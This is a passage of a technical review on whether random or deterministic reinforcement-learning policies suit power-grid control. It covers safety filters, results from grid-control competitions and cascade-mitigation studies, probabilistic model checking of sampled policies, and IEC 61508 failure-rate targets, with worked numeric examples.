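| Grid | Actions in total | Candidates kept | Steps, PPO alone | Steps, with risk weighting |
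|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 209 | 64 | 1,679 | 2,017 |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | 512 | 1,391 | 1,774 |
| 118-bus system | 73,357 | 512 | 113 | 435 |

On the 36-substation grid, the method earned 94.6% as much reward as a controller that simulated every candidate action one step ahead, and it took 0.92 milliseconds per step instead of 184. On the largest grid, where an opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once, the method kept the grid running for only 435 steps, or about 36 hours. That was almost four times as long as PPO, but a specialized competition agent lasted 718 steps.

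The experiments do not separate the effect of discarding actions from the effect of reweighting the rest. The two protect differently, because discarding an action sets its probability to zero, while reweighting can only make it less likely.

In the control-room example at 240 MW, the highest line loading is 80% if the controller does nothing, 67% after a redispatch and 120% after opening any line. With $\beta/\tau=10$ and no actions discarded, the adjusted scores give redispatch a probability of 58%, doing nothing 42% and each line opening about 0.005%. Redispatch has become the most probable action, and opening line A is about 100 times less likely than before. But if the state never changed, a controller deciding every five minutes would still open line A about once in 67 days. A penalty for triggering a filter has the same limitation, because it changes the policy's action probabilities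 without blocking any action.

Keeping only the best $K$ actions blocks most actions, but it compares them with each other instead of with a safety limit. If every action would overload a line, the controller still keeps $K$ of them. If only ten actions are safe and $K$ is 64, at least 54 unsafe actions could still be drawn. The network may also underestimate a dangerous action's risk. Enforcing a hard limit would require another check before the controller carries out the action.

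### Models, time and dead ends

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its predictions. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove that no controller can guarantee safety from a single measurement when the system's drift is unknown. At the edge of the safe set, measuring the current state does not show which way the system is moving, so any action might be wrong.

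A guarantee is possible with even a very short history of states and actions. Ray and colleagues construct a filter that leaves a stochastic policy alone while the margin is above a threshold and overrides it otherwise. Their proof assumes that engineers know in which directions the actions push the system and roughly how strongly, and that the state changes continuously. Redispatch on a grid may come close to continuous change, but line switching makes flows jump, so a filter for switching has to predict the jump before it happens.

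Simple checks fit easily into the time between decisions. The exhaustive search on the 36-substation grid took 184 milliseconds, and decisions are five minutes apart. More thorough checks require far more computation. Checking every pair of consecutive actions on that grid would take about 4.5 billion simulations. On the 14-substation grid, checking N-1 security for all 209 actions would take about 4,200 power-flow calculations just to cover the loss of each of its 20 lines. A filter that checks only the proposed action needs about 20 calculations, but it has to search for a replacement if that action fails.

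A check that looks only one step ahead can approve an action that makes a later overload unavoidable. Suppose the three lines carry 190 MW, demand rises by 5 MW every five minutes, and the city's generators are already at full output. The controller proposes opening line A, which it may not close again for half an hour. After five minutes, lines B and C will carry 97.5 MW each. That is 97.5% of line B's limit, so the proposal passes Malik's check at either threshold.

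After 15 minutes, line B carries 102.5 MW. The controller cannot close line A or raise generation in the city, and opening another line would make the overload worse. Ten minutes later, before line A may be closed again, line B trips and leaves line C at more than 170% of its limit. The filter had approved the one action it needed to block, and no safe action was available afterwards. A check three steps ahead would have caught the problem. Malik acknowledges that delayed overloads call for checks over several steps.

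Gros and colleagues include an action in the safe set only if the system can stay within its limits forever afterwards, not just at the current step. One way to verify this is to approve an action only if a known fallback plan would then keep the system within its limits under every disturbance in the given set. At the next step, the controller can follow that plan if it finds nothing better. Such plans are hard to find for a large grid, where switching changes the flows abruptly and waiting times remove options. Cheng and colleagues likewise assume that the designer already has a valid safe set, and they note that computing one is hard.

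### Random and deterministic proposals behind the same filter

The same filter can guard a deterministic policy. If the filter is exact and its safe set is valid, neither kind of policy leaves that set, so the choice between them depends on performance and ease of training. A stochastic policy has an advantage in training because some of its proposals fall inside the safe set even when its mean is outside. The designer can switch the noise off after training, but this changes the filtered actions. In the earlier example, it lowers the average redispatch from about 5.4 MW to 5 MW, because the policy then always proposes its mean of 4 MW, which the filter raises to that level.

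A filter also lets through actions that are safe but unnecessary. A stochastic policy may open a line when the grid can tolerate it but doesn't need it, which wears the switchgear and uses up the reserve kept for the next fault. Checking only line loading does not prevent this, and Malik's random controller shows how quickly approved actions can together cause a failure. A deterministic policy avoids random switching, but it may still repeat a bad action it learned in training.

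Stochastic and deterministic controllers also differ in how they are affected by the filter's mistakes. Suppose the filter wrongly approves opening line A in a state that occurs once a day, because of an error in its model. A softmax controller that proposes this action with a probability of 0.5% each time has an 84% chance of opening the line at least once within a year. A deterministic controller opens it on the first day if that is its chosen action in that state, and never opens it if its chosen action is to do nothing.

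## What power-grid experiments show

Researchers use policy gradients for power-grid control despite doubts about random actions. Van der Sar and colleagues reviewed 26 controllers for grid operation, many of them entries to the L2RPN competitions, and found that 11 used PPO, far more than used any other algorithm. The comparisons they cite also favour PPO over SAC and over advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler policy-gradient method. Most of these designs, though, put checks between the policy's random draws and the grid. Fixed rules determine when the policy may act, and the controller often uses a simulator to choose which of the policy's proposals to carry out.

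### What the competition winners did

The competitions concentrate on switching, which includes opening and closing lines and *bus splitting*. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors that join its lines, generators and loads. Moving some of these elements to the second busbar splits the substation into two nodes and changes the routes that power can take. Bus splitting costs almost nothing, unlike redispatch, but there are 178 ways to do it on one version of the 14-substation grid and 66,810 on the 36-substation grid.

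One of the two winners in 2019 used a policy-gradient network and did not simulate its actions before taking them. The winner in spring 2020 used SAC, also without simulation. It is unclear from the survey whether these two controllers sampled their actions or took the most probable one. Later in 2020 the organizers added line attacks and a 118-substation grid, and every top-three entry in the survey's overview from then on used simulation. In 2022 the second and third places went to controllers that chose their actions by search, without any learning.

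Designers also shorten the list of actions before training. On the 36-substation grid, most of them kept between 0.3% and 1.6% of the bus-splitting actions, often the ones that a search program had chosen most frequently in simulated runs. One PPO controller had 208 actions left. A softmax over 208 actions still gives each of them some probability, but the policy can no longer sample many of the poor switching operations. However, the search may discard an action that looks weak on its own but works well in combination with another.

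### Acting only near a limit

Nearly all the controllers in the survey have an activation threshold, a peak line loading below which the controller does nothing or follows simple rules, such as reconnecting a line that is out. The thresholds range from 60% to 100%, with an average of 93%. Some controllers compare the current loading with the threshold, while others simulate one step of doing nothing and use the predicted loading.

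In the control-room example, the three lines carry 240 MW and the highest loading is 80%. With a threshold of 95%, the policy would not act in this state, so its 0.5% chance of opening line A would be harmless. But it also would not make the redispatch that N-1 security requires. It could first act only after a line had failed and another was overloaded.

Van der Sar and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold by training PPO controllers on the 14-substation grid at four thresholds, then testing them at the same threshold or a different one. The table gives the percentage of test runs that the controllers completed.

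| Threshold in the test | Trained at 80% | Trained at 90% | Trained at 95% | Trained at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.0 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 56.8 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 32.0 |
| 95% | 64.6 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 73.8 |

The controllers that used 99% in both training and testing did best. The controllers trained at 95% completed 78.6% of runs when they acted from 95% upwards, but only 1.8% when they acted from 80%. At 80%, they survived 19.1% of the time steps, slightly less than the 20.9% for a controller that never acts.

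These controllers did more harm the more often they acted. Random sampling could explain this, since each extra decision is another chance to draw a bad action. The policy's preferred actions could also be poor when the grid needs no help. Unfamiliar states are only part of the explanation, because controllers trained at 80% had seen such states and still completed 13% of runs. Repeating the tests with the policy always taking its most probable action would show how much of the harm came from sampling.

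A threshold of 99% works in Grid2Op because a moderately overloaded line stays in service for two more steps. A transmission operator who follows N-1 security cannot wait until a line reaches 99%, because by then the loss of another line would usually overload it.

### Simulating the candidates

*Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, the winner in late 2020, uses a stochastic policy to shortlist actions. The policy network assigns each action a probability, and the controller keeps the $K$ most probable, then carries out the one with the lowest risk, measured by line loading. It compares several proposals every time it acts, whereas a shield intervenes only when a proposal is dangerous.

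With $K=2$, the shortlist in the control-room example contains doing nothing and redispatch. Simulated peak loading is 80% if the controller does nothing and 67% if it redispatches, so it always redispatches. With $K=5$, the shortlist would also contain the three line openings, but the controller would still redispatch because each opening leads to a loading of 120%. The controller always chooses the same action in a given state, even though the network outputs a probability distribution over actions.

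Random draws can also be useful in such a design. The controller that came third in 2022 drew 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch whenever the grid was in danger, simulated them, and took the one that lowered the peak loading most. A bad draw does no damage as long as the batch contains a better one, but the batch may contain no good action. If one combination in 100 relieves the overload, a batch of 1,000 will include none that work about once in 23,000 attempts. If only one in 1,000 does, this happens 37% of the time.

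How well this selection works depends on the simulation. Like a one-step filter, a one-step comparison can miss delayed overloads, and it may also reject an action that would help later. The 2022 winner addressed this by searching several steps ahead with a method adapted from AlphaZero, a program for board games. Other designers simulated the loss of further lines. One group chose its list of actions by testing each candidate with each line in a given set disconnected in turn (an N-1 test), which enlarged an earlier list from 208 actions to 508. The controller's competition score rose from 46.89 to 49.12, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and finishing every run scores 80. The group made other improvements at the same time, so the gain is not due to the N-1 test alone.

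### PPO without a simulator to correct it

Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO on the 14-substation grid to see what it achieves without choosing among simulated candidate actions. The controllers used bus-splitting actions with an activation threshold of 95%, and a fixed rule reconnected lines. Five controllers trained on the ordinary grid and five on a version with an opponent that attacks lines, and all ten were tested on both. The comparison was a *greedy* controller that simulated every available action one step ahead and took the one with the lowest peak loading. A full run lasts about four weeks.

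| Controller | Runs completed, no attacks | Steps survived, no attacks | Runs completed, attacks | Steps survived, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0% | 9.0% |
| PPO, trained without attacks | 78.6% | 87.3% | 0% | 4.7% |
| PPO, trained with attacks | 35.4% | 57.9% | 0% | 5.7% |

PPO clearly learned something useful, and it took about 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 370 for the greedy controller. But the greedy controller completed every attack-free run using the same set of actions, so PPO's failures in those runs were avoidable. It is unclear from the description of the experiments whether the tested PPO controllers sampled their actions, so the 21.4% of runs that PPO failed to complete could reflect unlucky samples, a policy that favored the wrong actions, or both.

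Even the greedy controller lasted only about two and a half days on average under attack. It never chooses actions at random, so random action selection cannot be the only reason controllers fail there. The opponent may remove lines faster than a controller can compensate with one substation change per step, or survival may require preparation that a one-step search does not provide.

The two PPO versions also differ in their training settings, which matters for the argument about noise. The controllers trained without attacks had no entropy bonus, while those trained with attacks had one with a coefficient of 0.01 and made three times as many passes over each batch of data. On the ordinary grid, the controllers trained with attacks used about 81 different substation configurations, compared with about 28 for those trained without. A more random policy would produce this pattern if the tests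 sampled actions, but so would a policy that had learned to respond to attacks, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Other design choices had effects as large as one might expect from switching off the noise. PPO completed 92.8% of runs without attacks, instead of 78.6%, when the network received only the line loadings and not generation, demand or topology. Restricting PPO to configurations in which every busbar in use has at least two lines, so that losing one line doesn't isolate it, lowered the figure to 53.6%. But the same restriction helped the controllers trained with attacks survive slightly longer under attack.

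The reward function had less influence. Six versions gave completion rates between 71.6% and 81.0%. The highest came from adding a penalty of 300 for a blackout and a bonus of 500 for finishing, and the lowest from the reward based on energy losses, although van der Sar and colleagues regard the differences as minor. Most of these rewards depend on spare line capacity or survival and offer little to gain from running the grid harder. That may be why the effect was smaller than the earlier calculation might suggest, in which a learner accepted blackouts in return for cheaper operation.

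### Three attempts to stop cascades

The competition grids test whether a controller can avoid trouble for weeks. Three other studies start with lines already out of service and test whether a controller can limit the cascade.

Zhou and colleagues' PPO controller starts its training from a do-nothing policy and may disconnect one line after each generation of outages. They tested it on systems with 14 and 118 buses, which are nodes where lines, generators or loads connect. Cascades on the 14-bus system began with the loss of one line or of two lines that met at a bus. Cascades on the 118-bus system began with the loss of two to four lines.

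The researchers compared 1,000 simulated cascades with and without the controller. On the larger system, the controller clearly reduced the number of cascade generations and line outages but reduced load shedding only slightly. They attribute this slight reduction to the small weight of load shedding in the reward. They present the results as curves and give no overall percentage. Doing nothing remained the most frequent action, and a small group of lines accounted for most of the disconnections. They do not state whether the controller sampled its actions from the policy during testing.

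Zhou and colleagues conclude that the disconnections do not make the system's condition worse. Their curves show that severe cascades became less common overall, but the curves could look the same if the controller improved many cascades and worsened a few. Comparing each cascade with and without control would show whether any got worse. Zhou and colleagues recommend confirming each action in practice with a fast simulation, which would also catch a bad action sampled by chance if the simulation ran before the switch opened.

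Meng and colleagues used DDPG to set the output of every generator. In their scenarios, a disaster such as an earthquake with aftershocks strikes in up to three stages, and each stage may start new overloads. After 300 training runs, they tested the controller on 1,000 more runs and graded each as a win or a loss. A win can still leave some demand unmet, but the reward for winning shrinks with the share of demand lost.

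| Generator control | Wins, 14-bus | Wins, 118-bus |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Maximum output | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Half of maximum output | 85.6% | 97.0% |

On the 118-bus system, DDPG won only eight more runs in 1,000 than a rule that fixed every generator at half its maximum, a difference that chance alone could produce. Unlike either fixed rule, though, DDPG performed well on both systems. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the controller's actions were similar, so it may have learned little more than a suitable constant output for each system.

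The poor score of random output is little evidence about trained stochastic policies, because this baseline had not learned to prefer any output. Meng and colleagues also do not say whether they switched off DDPG's exploration noise for the final test. If they left it on, the controller they tested was not deterministic either.

*Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026) compared several line-switching learners on the same cascades. Each cascade starts with two random line failures. The simulator then trips the most overloaded line, recalculates the flows and repeats until no further line fails. At each step the controller may disconnect one line or do nothing. The experiments used 400 cascades for training and 100 new ones for testing on each of three systems.

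The main proposal, Graph PPO, gives the neural network a map of which lines meet at the same bus. Each line's score then depends on its own loading, system-wide totals, and the condition of lines up to two connections away. The table gives the average number of lines lost per cascade, including those the controller disconnected.

| Control | 39-bus | 57-bus | 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 26.3 | 102.3 |
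| Random switching | 24.0 | 33.2 | 128.9 |
| Fixed heuristic | 25.6 | 33.1 | 152.8 |
| DQN | 18.9 | 25.9 | 107.4 |
| Graph DQN | 18.9 | 24.8 | 105.9 |
| PPO | 18.9 | 25.8 | 104.4 |
| Graph PPO | 16.2 | 20.9 | 87.4 |

Graph PPO reduced the size of cascades by 15.72%, 20.54% and 14.54% on the three systems. The count includes deliberate disconnections as well as failures, so replacing one with the other would not have reduced it. Lost load fell by 27.77% and 24.51% on the two smaller systems but by only 4.81% on the largest, where the average cascade still took out 87 of 186 lines.

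Unguided random switching made cascades about a quarter larger on all three systems, which supports the premise that arbitrary switching is dangerous on a stressed grid. But a deterministic rule that repeatedly disconnects the line whose loss should affect the others least did no better. It led to more lost lines than random switching on two of the three systems.

The trained controllers' performance also did not depend consistently on the type of policy. DQN, which is deterministic apart from exploration, and plain PPO performed almost equally on the smaller systems, and both did worse than no control on the largest. Graph PPO performed much better than Graph DQN, but the two differ in their whole method of learning, not only in policy type. Some of the gap could also be luck in training, because the reported spreads describe variation among the 100 test cascades, not among repeated training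 runs.

Sami and colleagues do not make clear how their controllers chose actions in the final test. They write that plain PPO and A2C turn scores into probabilities and pick the most probable action. For the graph versions, they say only that the probabilities are used to pick an action, and they give no separate rule for testing. They also mention an exploration rate and an entropy bonus in training, which suggests that the controllers did not always take the most probable action during training.

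### Why the three results cannot be ranked

| | Zhou and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Sami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | PPO, starting from doing nothing | DDPG | Graph PPO |
| Systems | 14 and 118 buses | 14 and 118 buses | 39, 57 and 118 buses |
| Actions | Disconnect one line or none | Set every generator's output | Disconnect one line or none |
| Compared with | No control | Random, maximum and half output | No control, random switching, heuristic, other learners |
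| Result | Fewer outages, slightly less load shedding | 95.5% and 97.8% wins | Cascades 15.72%, 20.54% and 14.54% smaller |
| Final test | Not stated | Exploration noise not mentioned | Unclear |

The 97.8% win rate and the 14.54% reduction in cascade size measure different things and can't be converted into each other. The baselines also differ in difficulty. In Meng and colleagues' 118-bus system, fixing every generator at half output wins 97% of runs, so a learner had little room to improve. In Sami and colleagues' version, an uncontrolled cascade destroys more than half the lines. Although the two systems share a name, one has 179 lines and the other 186.

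The simulated cascades follow different rules too. Zhou and colleagues trip each overloaded line with a probability that depends on its loading. Sami and colleagues always trip the most overloaded one and use a linear approximation of power flow that leaves out voltage. Meng and colleagues calculate voltages but add new damage between stages. A controller that works well under one set of rules might fail under another, and none of the three studies tested its controller in another's simulator.

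All three calculate steady states and leave out how voltages change from second to second, which matters in some blackouts. Vittal and Wang (2022), in *Machine Learning Based Preventive and Corrective Control to Prevent Cascading Failures*, simulated those changes in detail. They used DDPG to adjust the voltage targets of generators after a disturbance, on a 9-bus system and on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. They report that voltages recovered quickly and steadily with the controller but declined slowly under conventional control. They do not say in their summary whether exploration noise was off in the tests. A DDPG controller that raises a voltage target gradually also has a different task from a PPO controller that decides whether to open a line, so the result is no reason to prefer deterministic policies for switching.

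### An experiment that would isolate sampling

Measuring the harm done by sampling actions at random requires holding everything else fixed, including the trained network. One could train ten PPO controllers, freeze them, and run each on the same cascades twice, once sampling from the policy and once taking the most probable action. Demand, wind, initial failures and any random tripping of lines should be identical in both runs. Jang and colleagues made this kind of comparison on Atari games, but their results do not show how a power grid responds to a bad sampled action.

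Detecting a difference between low blackout rates takes many runs. Suppose a controller causes a blackout in 1% of runs when it takes the most probable action and in 2% when it samples its actions. With independent runs, an experimenter would need about 2,300 runs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test on 100 cascades, like that of Sami and colleagues, would probably miss the difference. Using the same cascades for both rules would reduce the number of runs needed, and repeating each sampled run with new random draws would show how much the outcome depends on chance.

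A simulator also allows a more direct test of whether random sampling caused a blackout. After a sampled run ends in one, the experimenter can go back to each step where the controller did not take its most probable action, substitute that action, and continue from there. If the blackout disappears in nearly all repetitions, the draw was probably responsible. If it still happens, the cause lies in the policy's preferences or the state of the grid. Successful runs should be tested the same way, because some draws may have prevented a blackout by replacing a wrong preferred action.

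Further runs could add, one at a time, an activation threshold or a simulator that chooses among the top candidate actions. If sampling did harm on its own but made no difference with the simulator, that would support designs like the 2020 winner. Training a DDPG or DQN controller would not isolate the effect of sampling, because it changes the learning method as well as the randomness of the final policy.

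### Advice or automatic control

RTE started the competitions to explore whether learning could assist operators, and the 2021 edition made working with them part of the task. The controller could raise an alarm when it expected to fail. If a blackout followed, the controller earned points for a timely warning and more for naming the correct region out of three, but it lost points if the alarm was missing or badly timed. A limited attention budget kept it from calling the operator constantly. The winning entry raised an alarm when its search found no way to remove an overload.

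Zhou and colleagues likewise propose their controller as a tool that recommends actions to operators, and a further paper by the 2022 winning team discusses fitting such a controller into existing control-room work. These proposals for assisting operators do not show what operators permit. All the grid experiments described here took place in simulation, and they do not establish whether any grid operator had let a learned controller act without human approval by late 2026.

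When the controller is an adviser rather than automatic, an operator can refuse a recommendation to open line A, so a rare bad draw need not reach the grid. But random draws would make the advice inconsistent. If the operator asked the sampled controller in the control-room example for advice twice in the same state, the two answers would differ 41% of the time, mostly between doing nothing and redispatching. An adviser could avoid this by showing the most probable action, or by listing the leading candidates with their simulated line loadings and letting the operator choose.

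## Verification and approval for use

Before a controller may switch power lines on its own, its designers have to convince someone else that it is safe enough. They cannot guarantee which action a stochastic controller will take, but they can state its probability of failure, which a program can calculate if the policy and the grid model are both fixed.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

After training, a stochastic policy gives each action a fixed probability in each state, and the grid model gives the probability of each next state. Multiplying the two and adding over the actions gives

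$$T(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

This describes a *Markov chain*, a system that moves at random between states and leaves no decisions open. The probability $x(s)$ of eventually failing from state $s$ is 1 in a failed state, 0 where failure is out of reach, and otherwise

$$x(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s)\,x(s').$$

A *probabilistic model checker* solves these equations for all states together. It includes branches that a simulation would almost never sample.

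This version of the control-room example has four states. In the *normal* state, the three lines carry 240 MW. In the *overloaded* state, one line is out. The run ends in either the *relieved* state, after a redispatch, or the *blackout* state. To keep the example small, we assume that waiting once in the overloaded state causes a blackout.

| State | Action | Probability of the action | Next state |
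|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Do nothing | 72% | Normal (99.9%) or overloaded after a fault (0.1%) |
| Normal | Redispatch | 26.5% | Relieved |
| Normal | Open a line | 1.5% | Overloaded |
| Overloaded | Redispatch | 90% | Relieved |
| Overloaded | Do nothing | 10% | Blackout |

From the normal state, the chance of staying there is $0.72\times0.999=0.71928$, and the chance of moving to the overloaded state is $0.015+0.72\times0.001=0.01572$. The blackout probability is therefore

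$$x=0.71928\,x+0.01572\times0.1,\qquad x\approx0.56\%.$$

About 95% of the overloads come from the controller's own line openings and the rest from faults.

If the designer switches off the randomness, the controller does nothing in the normal state and redispatches in the overloaded one. The chain then has three branches instead of five, and none leads to a blackout.

Switching off the randomness can also increase the risk, as in the earlier example where a wrong action had a probability of 55%. If the policy has that probability of doing nothing in the overloaded state, the sampled controller has a blackout probability of about 3%, while the deterministic one causes a blackout after the first fault. If only a fault can change the state, the deterministic controller's blackout probability is 1.1% within an hour, 25% within a day and 100% eventually, so engineers have to state the period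 that a failure probability covers.

### Model checking of sampled policies

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, automated this construction. Their program starts from the initial state, queries the neural network for its action probabilities, adds every state that any action with nonzero probability can reach, and repeats this for the new states. It then passes the chain to Storm, an existing model checker. Because the program only queries the network, the method works with any number of layers and neurons. The states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must have no memory.

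Researchers trained PPO policies for three simplified games and compared the results with *deterministic safety estimates*, which follow only the most probable action in each state.

| Game and event | States, top action only | States, sampled | Result, top action only | Result, sampled | Time, top action only | Time, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, crossing the road | 123 | 496 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.5 s | 11 s |
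| Freeway, turning back | 21 | 272 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 s | 6 s |
| Crazy Climber, collision | 8,192 | 40,960 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 146 s | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance, collision within 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s |

In Crazy Climber, an analysis that followed only the policy's most likely action suggested that a collision never happens, but the sampled policy is certain to collide eventually. Checking the deterministic version is therefore not enough to approve a sampled controller. The result is weak evidence of how dangerous the sampling is, because the calculation had no time limit, and even a one-in-a-million chance of collision per step could make the probability of an eventual collision 1.

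The sampled policies had between 4 and 25 times as many states to check. In every test, they reached as many states as the full game model contains, as expected from a softmax, so leaving out unreachable states did not reduce the number to check. On a grid the difference could be much larger. A controller with 208 switching actions can draw about 9 million different sequences in three decisions, whereas a deterministic controller follows one sequence for each course of demand and faults. Many of these sequences lead to the same grid configuration, but there would still be far too many distinct configurations for a program to list individually.

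A model checker can also calculate the highest failure probability that any policy could cause, without reference to the trained policy. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that, for properties of this kind, some deterministic policy without memory attains the highest probability and another attains the lowest, so the worst possible controller need not be random. If a safety filter removes enough actions to make even the worst case acceptable, engineers do not need to examine the network. In the four-state example, a filter that forbids opening lines and forbids waiting during an overload reduces the worst-case failure probability to zero.

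### Grouping continuous states

Line flows are continuous, so a program cannot list every state of a power grid. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) groups similar states into regions. For each region, an optimization program finds lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action. A model checker then assumes the worst combination within those bounds, which gives an upper bound on the true failure probability.

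In the example, a region might contain all flows between 235 and 245 MW. Suppose the probabilities within it range from 1% to 2% for opening a line, 25% to 28% for redispatch, and 70% to 74% for doing nothing. The worst combination is 2%, 25% and 73%, which gives a blackout probability of at most 0.77%, compared with 0.56% for the exact values used earlier. If the bound is too loose, the program splits the region and tries again. Smaller regions give tighter bounds but take longer to check.

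Bacci and Parker tested the method on PPO policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. They proved that a policy for keeping a ball bouncing was safe for 20 steps. For a car following another, the upper bound on the probability of a collision within 7 steps ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on how finely they divided the states. For a pendulum, the corresponding bound over 6 steps was 5.7%. These were typically the longest periods they could check within three hours, and the largest model had 24,184 regions. With one decision every five minutes, 7 steps would cover 35 minutes of grid operation.

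Random policies are not the only reason for the short horizons. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bacci and Parker had studied deterministic policies whose actions sometimes executed twice because of a fault. The program only had to find where the chosen action changes, without bounding any action probabilities, but it reached only 7 steps, with up to about 225,000 regions for a pendulum. The two studies used different faults, networks and ways of dividing the states, so comparing them does not show how much a policy's randomness shortens the horizon.

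### Progress in 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent example of these methods, *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a PPO policy that plans maintenance for three bridges over 20 years. The full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. Making the policy deterministic, with one action per state, reduced the model to 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions, which took 51 seconds to build and check. The probability that a bridge fails was 3.55%, compared with zero under the best possible policy. The deterioration rates were artificial, so these percentages do not describe real bridges. If the controller sampled from its 63 affordable combinations of repairs, the reduction would probably be much smaller.

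Tools that check a single decision are more mature. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes programs that take a region of states and either prove that the policy never chooses an unsafe action there or produce a counterexample. An unmasked softmax policy cannot meet that requirement because it gives every action a nonzero probability, but the same tools can check limits on the differences between the network's outputs. If a program proves that the score for doing nothing exceeds the score for opening line A by at least 16 throughout a region, the probability of opening the line there is below 1 in 8.8 million.

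Checks over many steps have scaled less well. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck and list rare events over long horizons as an open problem. Approximation speeds up some tasks. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, while a sampling method covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds. However, the remaining 9.5% may include rare failures that matter for approval.

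Memory can replace randomness when different states look alike, but it can also make a controller harder to verify. The methods of Gross and Spieker and of Gross exclude controllers with memory. A simple counter is manageable because engineers can treat its value as part of the state, but a network with internal memory has far too many possible memory states for that. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates how often such a network breaks a rule, with a stated error and confidence. It reports violation rates of about 1% for navigation on a 4×4 grid and about 13% on an 8×8 grid.

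Another approach avoids calculating the failure probability exactly, which *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as generally intractable. Engineers look for a *certificate*, a function $v$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failed state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of failing from state $s$ is then at most $v(s)$. In the four-state example, set $v$ to 0.01 in the normal state, 0.1 when overloaded, 0 when relieved and 1 in a blackout. The average after one step from the normal state is

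$$0.71928\times0.01+0.01572\times0.1\approx0.0088,$$

which is below 0.01. From the overloaded state it is exactly 0.1. The certificate thus proves a blackout probability of at most 1%, without solving for the true 0.56%.

Certificates suit stochastic policies because the average already includes the random choice of action, but finding one is hard. For neural-network controllers, *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the usual method of training a second network as the certificate and correcting it wherever a verifier finds a counterexample.

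### What failure-free tests can show

Testing needs no access to the network's internals. If the controller fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible:

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

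The rule applies to both random and deterministic controllers if the trials are drawn from the conditions of real use. Repeating one state counts as a new trial only if the controller or the simulator is random.

Estimating a failure probability takes more simulated runs than setting an upper bound on it after observing no failures. The general formula in *RECREG* (2026) requires about 1.8 million runs to estimate any failure probability to within 0.001 with 95% confidence. Methods that search for dangerous states need fewer. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with a search for critical regions that ordinary tests would seldom reach.

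### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. It defines four *safety integrity levels*, of which level 4 is the strictest. For a safety function that works continuously or more than once a year, each level sets a limit on dangerous failures per hour. Dividing by 12 gives the limit per five-minute decision, and the $3/n$ rule gives the failure-free operating time needed to show by testing alone that a system meets the limit.

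| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Per five-minute decision, below | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 12 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 120 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.2 billion | 34,000 years |

If every opening were dangerous, the softmax controller that opens line A about once every 17 hours would fail about 6,000 times as often as level 1 allows. A score gap of about 14 would reduce the failure rate to the level 1 limit, and a gap of about 21 would meet level 4. A controller that makes only 200 decisions a year could have a higher probability of a dangerous action per decision, up to about 1 in 2,300 for level 1.

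Engineers can accumulate the operating time in a simulator. If each step takes 10 milliseconds to compute, 100 processors could simulate 34,000 years in about four days. The test would cover only failures the simulator can produce, and engineers would have to repeat it after retraining the controller.

Meeting the target failure rate would not be enough for approval. The standard's failure-rate calculations mainly concern hardware that wears out or breaks at random. The standard treats software errors as design faults, which developers must prevent through their methods of specification, programming and testing. A harmful action sampled from the policy fits neither category well, because its timing is random but its probability comes from the design. An assessor could therefore reasonably reject a failure rate calculated from the softmax alone.

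IEC 61508 does not forbid random action selection, but it lists predictable behaviour among the desirable properties of a software design, which favours a deterministic controller. For safety integrity levels 2 to 4, it marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended", whether or not the program acts at random. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) found in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that no method yet existed for certifying machine-learning software, because the existing standards assume that people write the program's rules. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on artificial intelligence and functional safety, which offers guidance but sets no requirements.

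The standard also allows engineers to leave the controller outside the safety system and rely on separate protection, such as relays or a safety filter. They cannot then assume that the controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). The protection must provide the rest of the required risk reduction and meet the chosen safety level. This arrangement restricts a stochastic policy the least.

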